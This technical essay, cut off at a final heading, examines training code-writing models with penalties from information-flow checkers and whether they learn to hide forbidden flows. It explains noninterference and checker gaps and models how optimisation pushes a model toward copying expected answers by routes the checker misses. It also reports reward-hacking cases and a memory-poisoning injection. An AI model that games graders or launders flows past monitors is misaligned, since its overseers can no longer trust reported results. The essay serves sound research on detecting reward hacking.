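# Training code-writing models against information-flow checkers, and whether they learn to hide the flows

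## What a flow checker reports and how its verdict enters training

An information-flow checker is a tool that determines whether information from one place (the source) can influence another (the sink). Computer scientists have developed such tools since the 1970s, mostly to keep secrets out of public output and hostile input out of sensitive commands. They may also be useful in training code-writing language models. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a training program adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. Some attempts score well because they cheat. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) lists published cases in which models used test datasets to cheat on machine-learning tasks or overrode the programs that were supposed to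 evaluate their code. A flow checker can catch some of this cheating, and a developer can subtract points for whatever it catches, but it is much less clear what the model learns from losing those points.

A coding agent is a language model that works in a local file system through tools; *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions tools that read files, write them and run commands. Suppose such an agent trains on programming tasks, and a grader compares its answers with expected outputs stored in a file that the agent's program can open. The program can get full marks by solving the problem or by returning the file's contents. To catch the second case, the developer runs a flow checker over every submission, with the file as source and the submitted answer as sink. The checker flags any program in which the file's contents reach the answer.

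A developer who can move the file out of the agent's reach should do that first. This is not always possible, because an agent that has to run a project's tests needs access to them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes sandboxing, which determines whether an agent has access to some data, from flow control, which constrains what happens to the data afterwards.

### The vocabulary, on ten lines of code

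```python
key = read("expected.txt")        # 1
mine = solve(task)                # 2
ok = grade(mine, key)             # 3
if not ok: mine = revise(mine)    # 4
a = key[0]                        # 5
if key[0] % 2 == 0: b = 0         # 6
else: b = 1                       # 7
submit(mine)                      # 8
submit(a)                         # 9
submit(b)                         # 10
```

No sensible program would submit three answers. The three calls stand together here only for comparison.

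Line 1 is the source and lines 8 to 10 are sinks. The checker attaches a label, called taint, to `key` and copies it to whatever the program computes from `key`. So `a` becomes tainted on line 5 and reaches the sink on line 9. This is an explicit flow, meaning the information travels by assignment or computation.

The variable `b` is trickier because it only receives the constants 0 and 1, neither of which came from the file, but its value reveals whether the first expected output is even or odd. This is an implicit flow, in which information passes through a control decision. *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* uses nearly the same test, taken from Denning, to copy the last bit of a secret. *Stack-based access control and secure information flow* describes Denning and Denning's 1977 remedy, which treats the control state as a variable with its own label. Every assignment inside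 a branch that depends on tainted data then produces a tainted result, so `b` is labeled as tainted.

Applied literally, that rule also rejects `mine`, because line 3 compares the agent's answer with the file and line 4 acts on the result. The checker would therefore flag an agent for revising its work after a failed test. The developer avoids this by declaring the pass or fail result a permitted release, which is called declassification. Each result still reveals one bit. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) notes that an observer with enough attempts can recover the whole secret through a similarly small leak, so a careful policy also limits how often the agent may call `grade`.

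A sanitiser is the counterpart of declassification for hostile input. It makes tainted data harmless, and the checker then drops the label. The usual example is a database query that keeps user input separate from the command. The running example has declassification but no sanitiser, because nothing makes a stolen answer harmless. In the checker's settings, both are entries in a list of functions whose results are treated as untainted, and one wrong entry hides every flow through that function.

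A sound checker misses no forbidden flow within the model of execution it assumes. A tool that followed only assignments would flag line 9 but pass line 10, so it would be unsound even for this fragment. A sound checker can still raise false alarms, and a tool that flagged every program would be sound. A sound checker can also miss flows outside its assumed model. For example, a proof about the values of variables doesn't cover what an observer could learn from running time.

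### Noninterference, and three ways of checking

Taint rules approximate a property that Goguen and Meseguer proposed in 1982 under the name noninterference. Write p for the public input, s for the protected input, and P(p, s) for everything an observer can see of the program's output. Then P satisfies noninterference if

for all p, s and s′: P(p, s) = P(p, s′).

Noninterference requires that any two runs with the same public input have the same public output. In the example, p is the task and s is the file of expected outputs. If the program is run again with the same task but different numbers in the file, the value from line 9 changes whenever the first number does, and the value from line 10 changes whenever that number goes from even to odd. Running a program twice with only the protected data changed is called a two-run test. A difference between the outputs disproves noninterference,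 but a match shows only that those two runs agree.

Noninterference depends on a program's behaviour, not on how its code is written. *Predicate Pairing for Program Verification* (2017) gives an example of a program that adds f(secret) to a public variable and then subtracts the same amount, which it computes with a different function g. The final value does not depend on the secret, so the program satisfies noninterference, but a checker that only propagates labels will flag it.

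That definition compares only runs that terminate. *IFC Inside* (2015) also states a stricter version of the property, in which the secret must not affect whether a public computation finishes.

In another respect, the plain property is too strict. *Abstract interpretation-based approaches to Security* (2013) calls it extremely restrictive and discusses how to weaken it so that a policy can say which information may flow. The running example needs such a policy because the pass or fail result depends on the answer file. Let D(p, s) be the information the policy allows to flow. The weaker property requires P(p, s) = P(p, s′) whenever D(p, s) = D(p, s′), so two answer files that would give the agent the same grade must lead to the same submission. Line 8 now passes, while lines 9 and 10 still fail.

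Some checkers use static taint analysis, which reads a program's text without running it. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, built one for reinforcement learning. To find SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query, their detector first rewrites the program into a form that makes data dependencies explicit. It marks user inputs as sources and database calls as sinks, then searches the graph of possible execution orders for a path from a source to a sink with no sanitiser on the way. The analysis accounts for the order of statements but does not distinguish between different calls to the same function, which Yao and colleagues find sufficient for short, self-contained programs. They also favoured soundness, accepting some loss of precision. Their detector looks for weaknesses in the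 code a model writes, but the same method applies to the stolen answers in the running example, with a different source and sink.

Dynamic taint tracking inspects one execution, and values carry labels as the program runs. *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (2014) describes a small machine that works this way, with a secrecy label on each integer. A tracker identifies which file the program opened, which a static analysis may have to approximate if the program computes the file's name. Tracking reveals little about branches the program did not take. It is also harder with an agent, because data may pass through the model between tool calls. A language model mixes all its inputs, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists disentangling them as an open research challenge.

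A noninterference proof covers every pair of runs. *The Next 700 Relational Program Logics* (2019) presents a logic for reasoning about two runs side by side, and contrasts it with the more usual type systems, which reject programs that obviously interfere. A proof is the strongest of the three kinds of verdict, but training requires many verdicts. Wong and colleagues ran 400 training steps with 256 attempts at each, or 102,400 programs in a single run. At that volume, an automatic static or dynamic checker is more realistic, even though it makes errors.

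### From a verdict to a number

In reinforcement learning the policy is the model itself, taken as a rule for choosing what to write next. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines it as the code model that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the task and the tokens so far. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. The reward is the number that the training program assigns to the rollout: Wong and colleagues gave 3.0 for passing every test and 0.5 for code that compiles. Each update makes high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Most set-ups also include KL regularisation, a charge for moving away from the starting model π₀. The policy π is then trained to maximise

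E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted and β sets the price of drifting. Wong and colleagues set β to 0.001.

The checker's verdict enters through r. Let c be 1 if the checker flags the rollout and 0 if it does not. The penalised reward is

r = r_task − λ·c,

with λ as the size of the penalty. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, use the same form with a graded suspicion score between 0 and 1 in place of the yes-or-no c.

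Other reward functions are sums but are nearly equivalent. Yao and colleagues reward runnable code with α(1 − c) + (1 − α)·r_task, where r_task is the share of unit tests passed. Dropping the constant α and dividing by 1 − α gives r_task − λ·c, with λ = α/(1 − α). They average the two signals, so their λ is 1. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) also adds a weighted security term, from a static analyser, to a weighted functional term.

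The rewards used by Wong and colleagues show why λ is hard to set. A cheat that passes receives 3.5. Their standard penalty equals the correctness reward, 3.0, so a cheat that gets caught receives 0.5, the same as an honest failure that compiles. With a smaller penalty, a caught cheat would score higher than an honest failure. Jiang and colleagues point out the same problem in their own set-up when λ is 1 or less. A larger penalty makes a caught cheat score lower than an honest failure, but it does the same to a correct program that the checker flags by mistake, and the model learns to avoid whatever triggered the flag.

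### Five uses of the same verdict

A penalty is only one thing to do with a flag, and the alternatives differ in whether the model's updates depend on it.

The checker can serve as a runtime block. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a reference monitor, which permits or rejects each action before it takes effect. In the example, the monitor would refuse the submission. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) discusses two agent designs, CaMeL and FIDES, that suit this use well because the agent first writes code for the whole task, and a system can analyse that code's control and data flows before running it. Blocking a submission during training affects the model's updates because a refused submission earns no task reward, and the model learns from the missing reward much as it would from a penalty. In deployment,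 a block affects the model's updates only if somebody later trains on the logs.

Alerting a person does not block or change the action. Christodorescu and colleagues count approvals, audits and monitoring among the ordinary safeguards around agents. No training update depends directly on the alert, but alerts can still affect training indirectly. If an engineer reads forty alerts and then rewrites the tasks or restarts the run, the checker has influenced the next model. Training gets far less information from the checker this way than from a score on every rollout.

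A penalty is designed to make the updates depend on the verdict, but they also depend on it under screening, where the dependence is easier to overlook. Screening drops flagged rollouts from training instead of giving them a negative reward. In Wong and colleagues' version, a flagged rollout contributes nothing to the reward-based part of the update and is excluded from the average against which the other rollouts are compared. Only the KL term still applies to it. Suppose the model makes four attempts at one task, with Wong and colleagues' rewards and λ = 3. The advantage is a rollout's reward minus its group's average, before any rescaling.

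| Rollout | Task reward | Reward after penalty | Advantage with penalty | Advantage with screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, passes | 3.5 | 3.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Honest, fails | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| Forbidden flow, flagged | 3.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | dropped |
| Forbidden flow, missed | 3.5 | 3.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 |

A penalty trains the model away from a flagged attempt, but screening does not. If the checker misses a cheat, both methods reinforce it exactly as much as an honest solution.

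The last use is a held-out check, a measurement that never influences training or the choice between trained models. The second condition is easy to break, because a developer who compares five finished models and ships the one with the fewest flags has used the check to select a model. Jiang and colleagues show the value of a held-out check in a run where they penalised the model with a simple text detector. A monitor that had no part in the reward kept flagging shortcuts that the detector no longer caught. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* states the corresponding aim for training, which is to reduce a model's bad behaviour without making it harder to notice.

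Let f be the share of rollouts with a forbidden flow, q the share of those that the checker flags, and a the share of clean rollouts that it flags by mistake. The overall flag rate is

F = f·q + (1 − f)·a.

A fall in flags during training can mean that the model produces fewer forbidden flows or that the checker misses more of them. Suppose that early in training 400 of 1,000 rollouts contain a forbidden flow, and the checker catches 90 per cent of them with no false alarms, giving 360 flags. Later there are only 36 flags. The model may now produce a forbidden flow in only 40 rollouts, with the checker still catching 90 per cent. Or it may still produce one in 400 rollouts, with the checker catching only 9 per cent because the model has learned to launder the flow, which means writing code in which the forbidden information still arrives but the checker reports nothing. Laundering does not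 imply intent, since an update that favours unflagged rollouts is enough to produce it. The total penalty is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a measurement from outside the reward.

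## Which flows checkers miss, and what it costs to catch them

A model can learn to hide a flow only where the checker has a gap. Some gaps are bugs that a developer can fix. Others come from the method of analysis, and closing one usually makes the checker flag more harmless programs.

### Why no checker is exact

An exact checker would flag every program that contains a forbidden flow and no other program. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, explained why nobody can build one for a general-purpose language. Their argument relies on the halting problem: no program can determine, for every other program, whether it eventually stops. In a simplified version of the argument, `f` is any program that doesn't touch the answer file, and one more line follows it:

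```python
f()
submit(key[0])
```

The protected value reaches the submission only if `f` stops. An exact flow checker would therefore have to determine whether `f` stops, and no checker can do that for every possible `f`.

Denning and Denning avoided this problem by checking something easier. Their checker, which runs inside a compiler, looks for forbidden flows in the program's text, whether or not the program can ever execute them. A compiler can always finish that check, but it will reject some secure programs. In their example, an assignment is nested inside two tests, the outer requiring x to be zero and the inner requiring x not to be zero. The checker flags the assignment even though it can never run.

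The impossibility result rules out a checker that is exact on every program. A checker can still be exact on a restricted class, such as loop-free programs with a few small inputs, by trying every case. For ordinary code, a developer has to accept missed flows, false alarms or both.

Watching the program run doesn't solve the problem either. Noninterference compares pairs of runs, and a single run can look the same whether or not the program has the property. Suppose the secret s is either 0 or 1:

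```python
# Program A
y = 1
if s == 0: y = 0
submit(y)

# Program B
y = 1
if s == 0: y = 1
submit(y)
```

Program A, which follows an example by Denning and Denning, submits an exact copy of s. Program B always submits 1. When s is 1, both programs execute the same steps: they set y to 1, evaluate the test as false and submit 1. A monitor that checks only those steps must give both programs the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them. By contrast, one run is enough to show a violation of a rule such as "never open this file." Noninterference is a hyperproperty, meaning a property of a set of runs rather than of each run separately.

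### Branches

Program A contains an implicit flow. A tracker that labels variables only when the program assigns to them will catch it if s is 0, because the assignment inside the branch runs and y becomes tainted. If s is 1, the program skips that assignment, so y keeps its clean label even though its value still reveals s.

A static checker analyzes both branches, so Denning and Denning's rule of labelling the control state catches program A. It also flags program B. Later work calls this label the program-counter label, after the program counter, which records which statement the program is executing.

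A dynamic tracker can apply a stricter rule and stop the program before it changes an untainted variable inside a tainted branch. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) uses a rule of this kind in LLMBDA, a small programming language for agents with built-in flow tracking. Under this rule, both A and B stop when s is 0 and finish when s is 1. An observer who sees whether the program finished still learns one bit, and the rule has stopped a harmless run of B.

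In *Implicit Flows*, King, Hicks and colleagues (2008) measured how many false alarms the program-counter label produces. They ran a static checker called JLift on six pieces of security-critical Java code: three login methods from an SSH library and three cryptographic functions. They marked passwords, keys and similar data as secret and inspected the alarms by hand. They counted an alarm as true only if they could confirm that the program could execute the flagged path.

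| Cause of the alarm | Alarms | False alarms | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit flow | 17 | 0 | 0% |
| Ordinary branch | 46 | 14 | 30% |
| Possible null pointer | 475 | 455 | 96% |
| Possible array index out of bounds | 233 | 204 | 88% |
| All causes, including other exceptions | 887 | 725 | 82% |

Tracking implicit flows was useful, since 145 of the 162 true alarms were implicit. But exceptions, the errors that interrupt a running program, made the output hard to use. If a line inside a secret-dependent branch might crash, the crash could reveal which branch the program took, and in Java almost any line might crash. The checker could not rule out most of these crashes. It flagged nearly every line in one stretch of the DES encryption code, but King and colleagues confirmed by hand that none of those lines could fail.

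Programmers who work with such checkers find ways to suppress their warnings. King and colleagues examined Civitas, a voting system of about 13,000 lines written in Jif, the language on which JLift is based. It contained 568 empty handlers for unexpected exceptions. In 429 of them, the programmers had named the exception `imposs`, for impossible, though some of these exceptions may have been possible.

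A developer could ignore exceptions altogether. On King and colleagues' code, this would leave 63 alarms, only 14 of them false, but it would discard more than 110 true ones. Many of the true alarms were minor, such as one about ciphertext whose length depended on the length of the message, though King and colleagues did not try to judge how serious each leak was. Their percentages are shares of alarms, so they don't show what share of clean rollouts the checker flags, which matters most for a penalty. A short solution to a programming task may have far fewer secret-dependent branches than a login routine.

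*An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019) is more encouraging about lightweight checkers. It covers 56 JavaScript programs, each with at least one real security problem that flow analysis can detect. It distinguishes observable implicit flows, where the program executes an assignment inside a tainted branch, from hidden ones, where the information comes from an assignment that did not run. Only five programs contained hidden flows, and an analysis that ignored them still found every vulnerability. For most applications, tracking explicit flows alone was enough. The exceptions were some privacy-related browser programs, which also required tracking observable implicit flows.

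That finding supports using a lightweight checker on code that people write for ordinary reasons. It is much weaker evidence for using one on code from a model that is penalized for each flag, because training can change which kinds of flow are common.

### Encodings and trusted functions

Suppose the first expected answer is 255 and a program rewrites it in hexadecimal as `ff`. None of the original characters remain, but anybody can convert the number back, so a checker should keep the label on the new text. But it will drop the label if its settings list the conversion function as a sanitiser.

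This mistake is easy to make because a function can be a real sanitiser for one purpose and useless for another. Escaping special characters in a user's comment makes it safe to display on a web page, but doesn't protect a secret, because the escaped text still contains everything the user wrote. A list of trusted functions therefore has to specify the sink and the kind of policy for each entry, and a list copied from a web-security tool may be badly wrong for detecting stolen test answers.

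Denning and Denning give a safe default for functions whose results depend only on their arguments and public constants. The result takes the combined label of the arguments, whatever the function computes. They needed this rule for library procedures such as sorting. A sorting procedure must accept secret data, so a strict declaration would give its input and output the highest label, and sorting public data would never give a public result. With their rule, sorted data keeps the label it had before sorting.

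The rule needs an extension for library code that the checker can't read. King and colleagues gave each library object a single label, which applied to everything that went in or came out. A secret passed to the object kept its label, but harmless values from the same object could get that label too.

These defaults also keep labels on results that reveal almost nothing, such as the number of lines in the answer file, so the developer has to declassify them one by one. Garby and colleagues use a simple bound for one common kind of release, in which a program forces a value into one of n fixed options. Such a value carries at most log₂ n bits, so an email category chosen from eight options carries at most three bits, while a free-text summary has no such limit. The bound holds only if the program checks that the value is one of the eight, and it applies to each release separately, so a hundred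 such releases could carry 300 bits.

### Files and separate processes

One program copies the first expected answer into `notes.txt`, and a second program submits the contents of `notes.txt`. A checker that analyses each program alone finds no forbidden sink in the first, and it finds no protected source in the second because the data lost its label when the first program wrote it to disk.

This gap is serious for coding agents because they normally write a script, run it, read the log and write another script, and each command may be a separate process. Data stored in one conversation can also lead to a policy violation in a later one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app in which text from an untrusted document entered the app's long-term memory. The app then treated that memory as a trusted record of the user's preferences and sent later conversations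 to the attacker's server.

The remedy is to store the label with the data. In Denning and Denning's scheme, every file has a label, and before a program runs, the system checks that each file's label matches the one the program declares. The system also needs labels on its own state, because processes can pass a secret without changing any file's contents. In one of their examples, one process locks as many files as the secret value, and another counts the locks.

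File labels work best when somebody has analysed the programs that read and write the files. For arbitrary programs, the operating system can label whole processes. Once a process reads a protected file, everything it writes afterwards takes that file's label. Denning and Denning note that such mechanisms are easy to build because they ignore the structure of the program. This also makes them imprecise, because an output takes the labels of every input, including inputs that had no effect on it.

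A test runner might read the expected answers and write a log that records twelve tests passed and three failed. Under process labels the log becomes protected, although the agent needs it to fix its code. The developer can declassify the summary, but many test runners print expected values in failure messages by default, so somebody then has to make sure that this one never does.

### Channels outside the model of execution

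Denning and Denning prove that their compiler certifies only secure programs. The proof is for a language with assignments, input, output, branches and loops, and it does not cover events that this description leaves out.

They give the example of a program that keeps adding a secret number x to a running total and publishes the number of additions so far. Their basic mechanism would certify this program. But if the computer stops the program when the total becomes too large to store, the last published count reveals the approximate size of x. If the largest number the computer can store is 1,000 and the last count is 11, then x must be between about 83 and 91.

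A checker can account for this channel. Denning and Denning proposed disabling such interruptions unless the program declares how it will handle them, so that the compiler can analyse the handler with the rest of the program. In a modern language, this approach can produce many false alarms. Most of those King and colleagues found came from exceptions, which are interruptions of the same kind.

Running time is harder for a checker to cover. Suppose a program counts up to a secret number and then prints "done". It prints the same word for every secret, so it satisfies noninterference if the observer sees only the output, but an observer with a clock can estimate the number. Denning and Denning also list power consumption, noise and electromagnetic radiation as channels their mechanism cannot cover. They cite Lipner, who concluded that closing timing channels is difficult at best and may be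 impossible where programs share resources.

The usual remedy for timing leaks is to make every run take the same time. If grading normally takes between one and ten seconds, the system waits until ten seconds have passed before it returns a result. This raises no false alarms, but it wastes computing time on every task, and a run that takes eleven seconds must either fail or reveal that it was slow. Denying the agent access to a clock uses less computing time, but a coding agent that has to optimise a program's speed needs one.

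How much timing matters depends on what the agent can observe. If a submission is graded once and nothing returns to the agent, the time it took does little to help the agent steal answers. Timing matters more when the agent can call a tool thousands of times and measure how long each call takes.

Repetition causes the same problem with programs that stop early. Many proofs of noninterference allow a secret to affect whether a program finishes, because one run then reveals only about one bit. Garby and colleagues found an agent system that had a retry loop outside the code whose flows it tracked. Each retry could reveal another bit, so the limit per run gave little protection. They moved the loop into the tracked language. Their agent first tests its plan on an artificial copy of the environment, where the data can't be hostile, and uses the real tools only after the plan works.

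### When a language model handles the data

The remedies above rely on a checker being able to tell which inputs affected a result. But a language model mixes all its inputs, so a sound checker has to treat the output as depending on the whole context, which is all the text the model receives as input.

*SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep working across many queries, applies this assumption to a model that reads untrusted text but can't call tools. The model's output takes the combined labels of everything it read, plus the label of the program counter in case the decision to call the model depended on protected data. A summary, translation or paraphrase therefore keeps the label of the original, which closes the encoding gap for text that goes through the model.

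The drawback is that labels accumulate. If an agent reads a protected file in the fifth of forty tool calls, everything it writes in the remaining thirty-five carries the file's label, including a request to list a directory. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes the same effect in coarse-grained tracking, where fetching one web page marks the rest of the computation with that site's label.

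*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) examines this process, known as label creep, in a simulator, varying the number of agents, the connections between them and the tools each one had. Some features of the network correlated strongly with the loss of usefulness (rank correlation up to 0.96), so a developer can reduce the loss by dividing up the work sensibly. Better design could not eliminate it, however. These results come from simulations with conservative enforcement and don't predict how much usefulness a particular coding agent would lose.

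A developer can limit the spread of labels by having a separate conversation read the protected file and return a value to the surrounding program. The value keeps its label, but the program can store it or pass it to a permitted tool without showing it to the main model. This works until the main model needs to read the value to decide what to do next.

Another option is to estimate which inputs affected a tool call and drop the other labels. *Sightline* (2026) did this for an agent based on Qwen3-8B and removed 50.0 per cent of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9 per cent of episodes. That may be a good trade for an application that would otherwise be unusable, but the checker is no longer sound, because its labels depend on an estimate that is sometimes wrong.

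Garby and colleagues measured how much strict rules reduce task completion on banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools while some of the data they read contains hostile instructions. They reran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 and without the hostile instructions. It completed 32 of 48 runs with its flow policy off and 18 with it on. Their own agent completed 36 with tracking always on, partly because its plans may endorse data, which means declaring untrusted data acceptable for a particular use. Without this option, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

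The 48 runs cover only sixteen tasks, and the uncertainty on each of these figures is roughly 20 percentage points or more, so the smaller differences could be noise. Three of the tasks still clearly need endorsement, because they require the agent to read a file and take a sensitive action based on what it finds, which a strict policy forbids.

### Tracking data and proving noninterference

Because tracking implicit flows adds a lot of overhead, some agent systems deliberately track data and ignore branches. Garby and colleagues show exactly what this leaves out in LLMBDA, where a function's body runs under a program-counter label that includes the function's own label. Removing the function's label from one rule would turn their full flow tracking into data tracking.

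The change matters because agents often turn data into code. Suppose a model reads a protected file and, depending on what it finds, writes either a program that outputs 0 or one that outputs 1. Neither program contains any text from the file. If the system tracks only data, the program's text carries the file's label, but the number it outputs may not. In LLMBDA, everything the generated program computes takes the label of the conversation that produced the program, so the number is protected too.

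A checker needs to treat the conversation the way it treats a variable. If an agent sends the model a message only when a secret is true, the model's later replies can reveal whether the agent sent it. LLMBDA blocks a message inside a secret-dependent branch unless the conversation's label is already at least as restrictive as the branch's.

Garby and colleagues prove a version of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that the model writes during a run, and they checked the proof by computer. Because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, they adapted the original definition to compare the probabilities of outputs instead of single outputs. Roughly, if two inputs differ only in protected data, any difference between the two sets of probabilities must come from runs that fail to finish. They also prove that this difference, measured as half the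 sum of the gaps between the probabilities of each visible result, can't exceed the average of the two inputs' chances of not finishing. If a program always finishes with one secret and finishes 90 per cent of the time with another, the difference is at most 0.05.

### What sound and unsound checkers leave open

A sound checker can still let protected information through, either by a channel outside its model of execution, such as running time, or by a flow that the policy permits but the developer did not want. The second problem occurred in Garby and colleagues' experiment, where hostile instructions succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. Both were on a task that told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the agent's plan had endorsed them as trusted. The tracking worked as designed, and the same attack failed when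 endorsement was removed.

Policy errors are hard to find because they look like ordinary settings. The developer might leave a second copy of the answer file out of the policy, mark an error message as a permitted release, or allow too many calls to the grader. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats how to verify that a policy expresses what its users intended as an open research question. The code that stores and copies labels must also be correct, because a proof about a language does not cover errors in the checker that implements it.

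An unsound checker has these weaknesses and also misses flows inside the language it analyses. Information can pass through an untaken branch, a function with the wrong label rule or a file whose label was lost, and ordinary code can contain all three. Some of these flows may be very rare in existing programs, as hidden flows were in the JavaScript study. For training, their rarity matters less than whether the model can produce such code and whether an update would reinforce it.

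A sound checker for unrestricted Python would flag many honest programs. Python programs can build text and execute it as code, and a sound static checker that can't determine what the text will contain has to reject the program or assume the worst about it. Restricting submissions to a simpler part of the language reduces false alarms, but the model then learns to program only in that part.

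## What optimisation does with a checker's errors

A checker's random missed flows and false alarms mostly weaken the training signal. But if the checker always misses the same kind of flow, training can push the model toward writing that kind, even when the checker's average accuracy is high. A small calculation, with rewards taken from a real experiment, illustrates the difference but doesn't predict what any particular model will do.

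### Three behaviours and what they earn

Suppose a model given a programming task can try to solve it honestly, copy the expected answers by a route that the checker flags, or copy them by a route that the checker never flags. The rewards are again 3.5 for a pass, 0.5 for code that only compiles, and a penalty of 3.0. These come from Wong and colleagues, who put the honest success rate at about 35 per cent when cheating begins to spread.

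With no checker, copying always earns 3.5. An honest attempt earns 0.35 × 3.5 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 1.55 on average, which is 1.95 less than copying.

Now add a checker that gives the wrong verdict on a random 10 per cent of submissions. It catches nine copies in ten, whatever route they take, so copying earns

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

The checker also flags one honest attempt in ten, which lowers the average reward for honest work by 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.3, to 1.25. Honest work now earns the higher reward. Wong and colleagues give the same two figures, 0.8 and about 1.25. They mention false alarms only on correct attempts, which would give about 1.45, so the 1.25 seems to count false alarms on failed attempts too. Honest work earns more than 0.8 under either calculation.

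More generally, write q and a, as before, for the shares of copies and of honest attempts that the checker flags. With a penalty of λ, honest work pays better when

λ(q − a) > 1.95.

Statisticians call the difference q − a Youden's J. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses the same index to analyse a simpler case, in which a yes-or-no verdict on the answer is the whole reward. There, J is the rate at which right answers earn the reward minus the rate at which wrong ones do. If p is the share of wrong answers, it changes during training at the rate

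−η · (J/σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η sets the speed of learning and σ(p) is the spread of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. At zero, the model drifts.

A penalty on copying must also outweigh the 1.95 that copying gains in task reward. With 10 per cent random errors, J is 0.8 and any penalty above about 2.4 is enough. With 30 per cent, J falls to 0.4 and the penalty has to exceed about 4.9. A developer can therefore make up for random errors with a larger penalty, as long as J stays positive.

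Suppose a deterministic checker replaces the random one. It always flags the first copying route and never flags the second, which might, for example, pass through a file whose label was lost. It still raises false alarms on 10 per cent of honest attempts. Copying by the first route then earns 0.5, honest work still earns 1.25, and copying by the second route earns the full 3.5. For the second route q is zero, so λ(q − a) is negative and no penalty can make honest work earn more than copying by that route.

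An accuracy test before training might not distinguish the deterministic checker from the random one. If nine in ten copies take the flagged route at the start, both checkers catch 90 per cent of copies.

### How far training moves the model

KL regularisation, which charges the model at a price β for moving away from its starting point π₀, limits how far it follows these incentives. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the policy that maximises reward minus this charge:

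π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

Here x is an output, r(x) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the expression for unflagged copying (u) by the one for honest work (h) removes Z and gives the odds between them:

(π₀ᵤ/π₀ₕ) · exp((rᵤ − rₕ)/β).

The formula applies to single outputs, so using one average payoff for each behaviour is a simplification.

Suppose the model starts with 90 per cent honest attempts, 9 per cent flagged copying and 1 per cent unflagged copying. The gap between unflagged copying and honest work is 3.5 − 1.25 = 2.25. The table gives the mix at the optimum for several values of β and the penalty λ.

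| β | λ | Honest | Flagged copying | Unflagged copying | Odds, unflagged to honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 86.8% | 4.1% | 9.1% | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 49.4% | 1.1% | 49.5% | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1.1% | under 0.1% | 98.9% | 90 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 15.4% | 76.1% | 8.5% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 35.4% | under 0.1% | 64.6% | 1.8 |

The result is very sensitive to β because β sits inside an exponential. Halving it from 0.5 to 0.25 multiplies the odds by 90.

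At β = 0.5, introducing the penalty of 3 reduces copying of both kinds from about 85 per cent of submissions to 51 per cent. But unflagged copying rises from 8.5 to 49.5 per cent, because the penalty removes most flagged copying and other kinds of submission take up its share. If the checker ran without affecting the reward, it would flag about 78 per cent of submissions at the optimum. With the penalty, it flags about 6 per cent, mostly false alarms, although about half of all submissions still copy the answers.

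Doubling the penalty λ to 6 makes the mix worse, raising the odds of an unflagged copy against honest code from 1.0 to 1.8. An unflagged copy never incurs the penalty, so λ affects these odds only through false alarms on honest code. The payoff gap is 1.95 + λa, and with the false-alarm rate a at 10 per cent, the larger penalty cuts the honest payoff from 1.25 to 0.95. If the checker raised no false alarms, the odds would be about 0.55 at every penalty, and a larger λ would only suppress flagged copying further.

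False alarms matter even when missed flows seem the greater danger. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, designed a security reward to limit them. Their system attacks the model's program and, during training, withholds the reward only if a deterministic rule finds a violation in an actual run, so uncertain cases still earn it. They argue that false alarms would repeatedly penalise correct code and push the model toward over-defensive programs that work less well.

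False alarms can also make giving up more rewarding than trying. A program that compiles but solves nothing and never triggers a flag gets a reward of 0.5. This is more than an honest attempt gets once λa exceeds 1.05. With a penalty of 6, a false-alarm rate just above 17.5 per cent is enough. A few of Wong and colleagues' runs ended up producing only unflagged non-answers.

The values of β in the table are much higher than the 0.001 Wong and colleagues used. At 0.001, the exponent in the odds would be 2,250, and the starting shares would hardly matter at the optimum. A real run stops long before it reaches the optimum, so its length and the behaviours the model happens to sample matter more than the KL term.

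*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) measured the effect of β using a lie detector instead of a flow checker. When the detector caught about 70 per cent of deceptive responses, models trained with β below 0.05 gave undetected deceptive responses about 90 per cent of the time. Raising β brought deception toward zero. With a detector that caught about 90 per cent of deceptive responses, β made much less difference. These values of β don't transfer to the table, because the effect of β depends on its size relative to the rewards.

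A KL penalty limits how far training moves the model from its starting point, but it may not improve the result at a given distance. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) relays an earlier finding that, at the same KL distance, training with an explicit KL penalty achieved a higher training reward than training without one, but no more of the quality the reward was meant to measure. Stopping training early at a chosen KL distance may therefore protect about as well as a penalty.

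### Random and systematic errors in experiments

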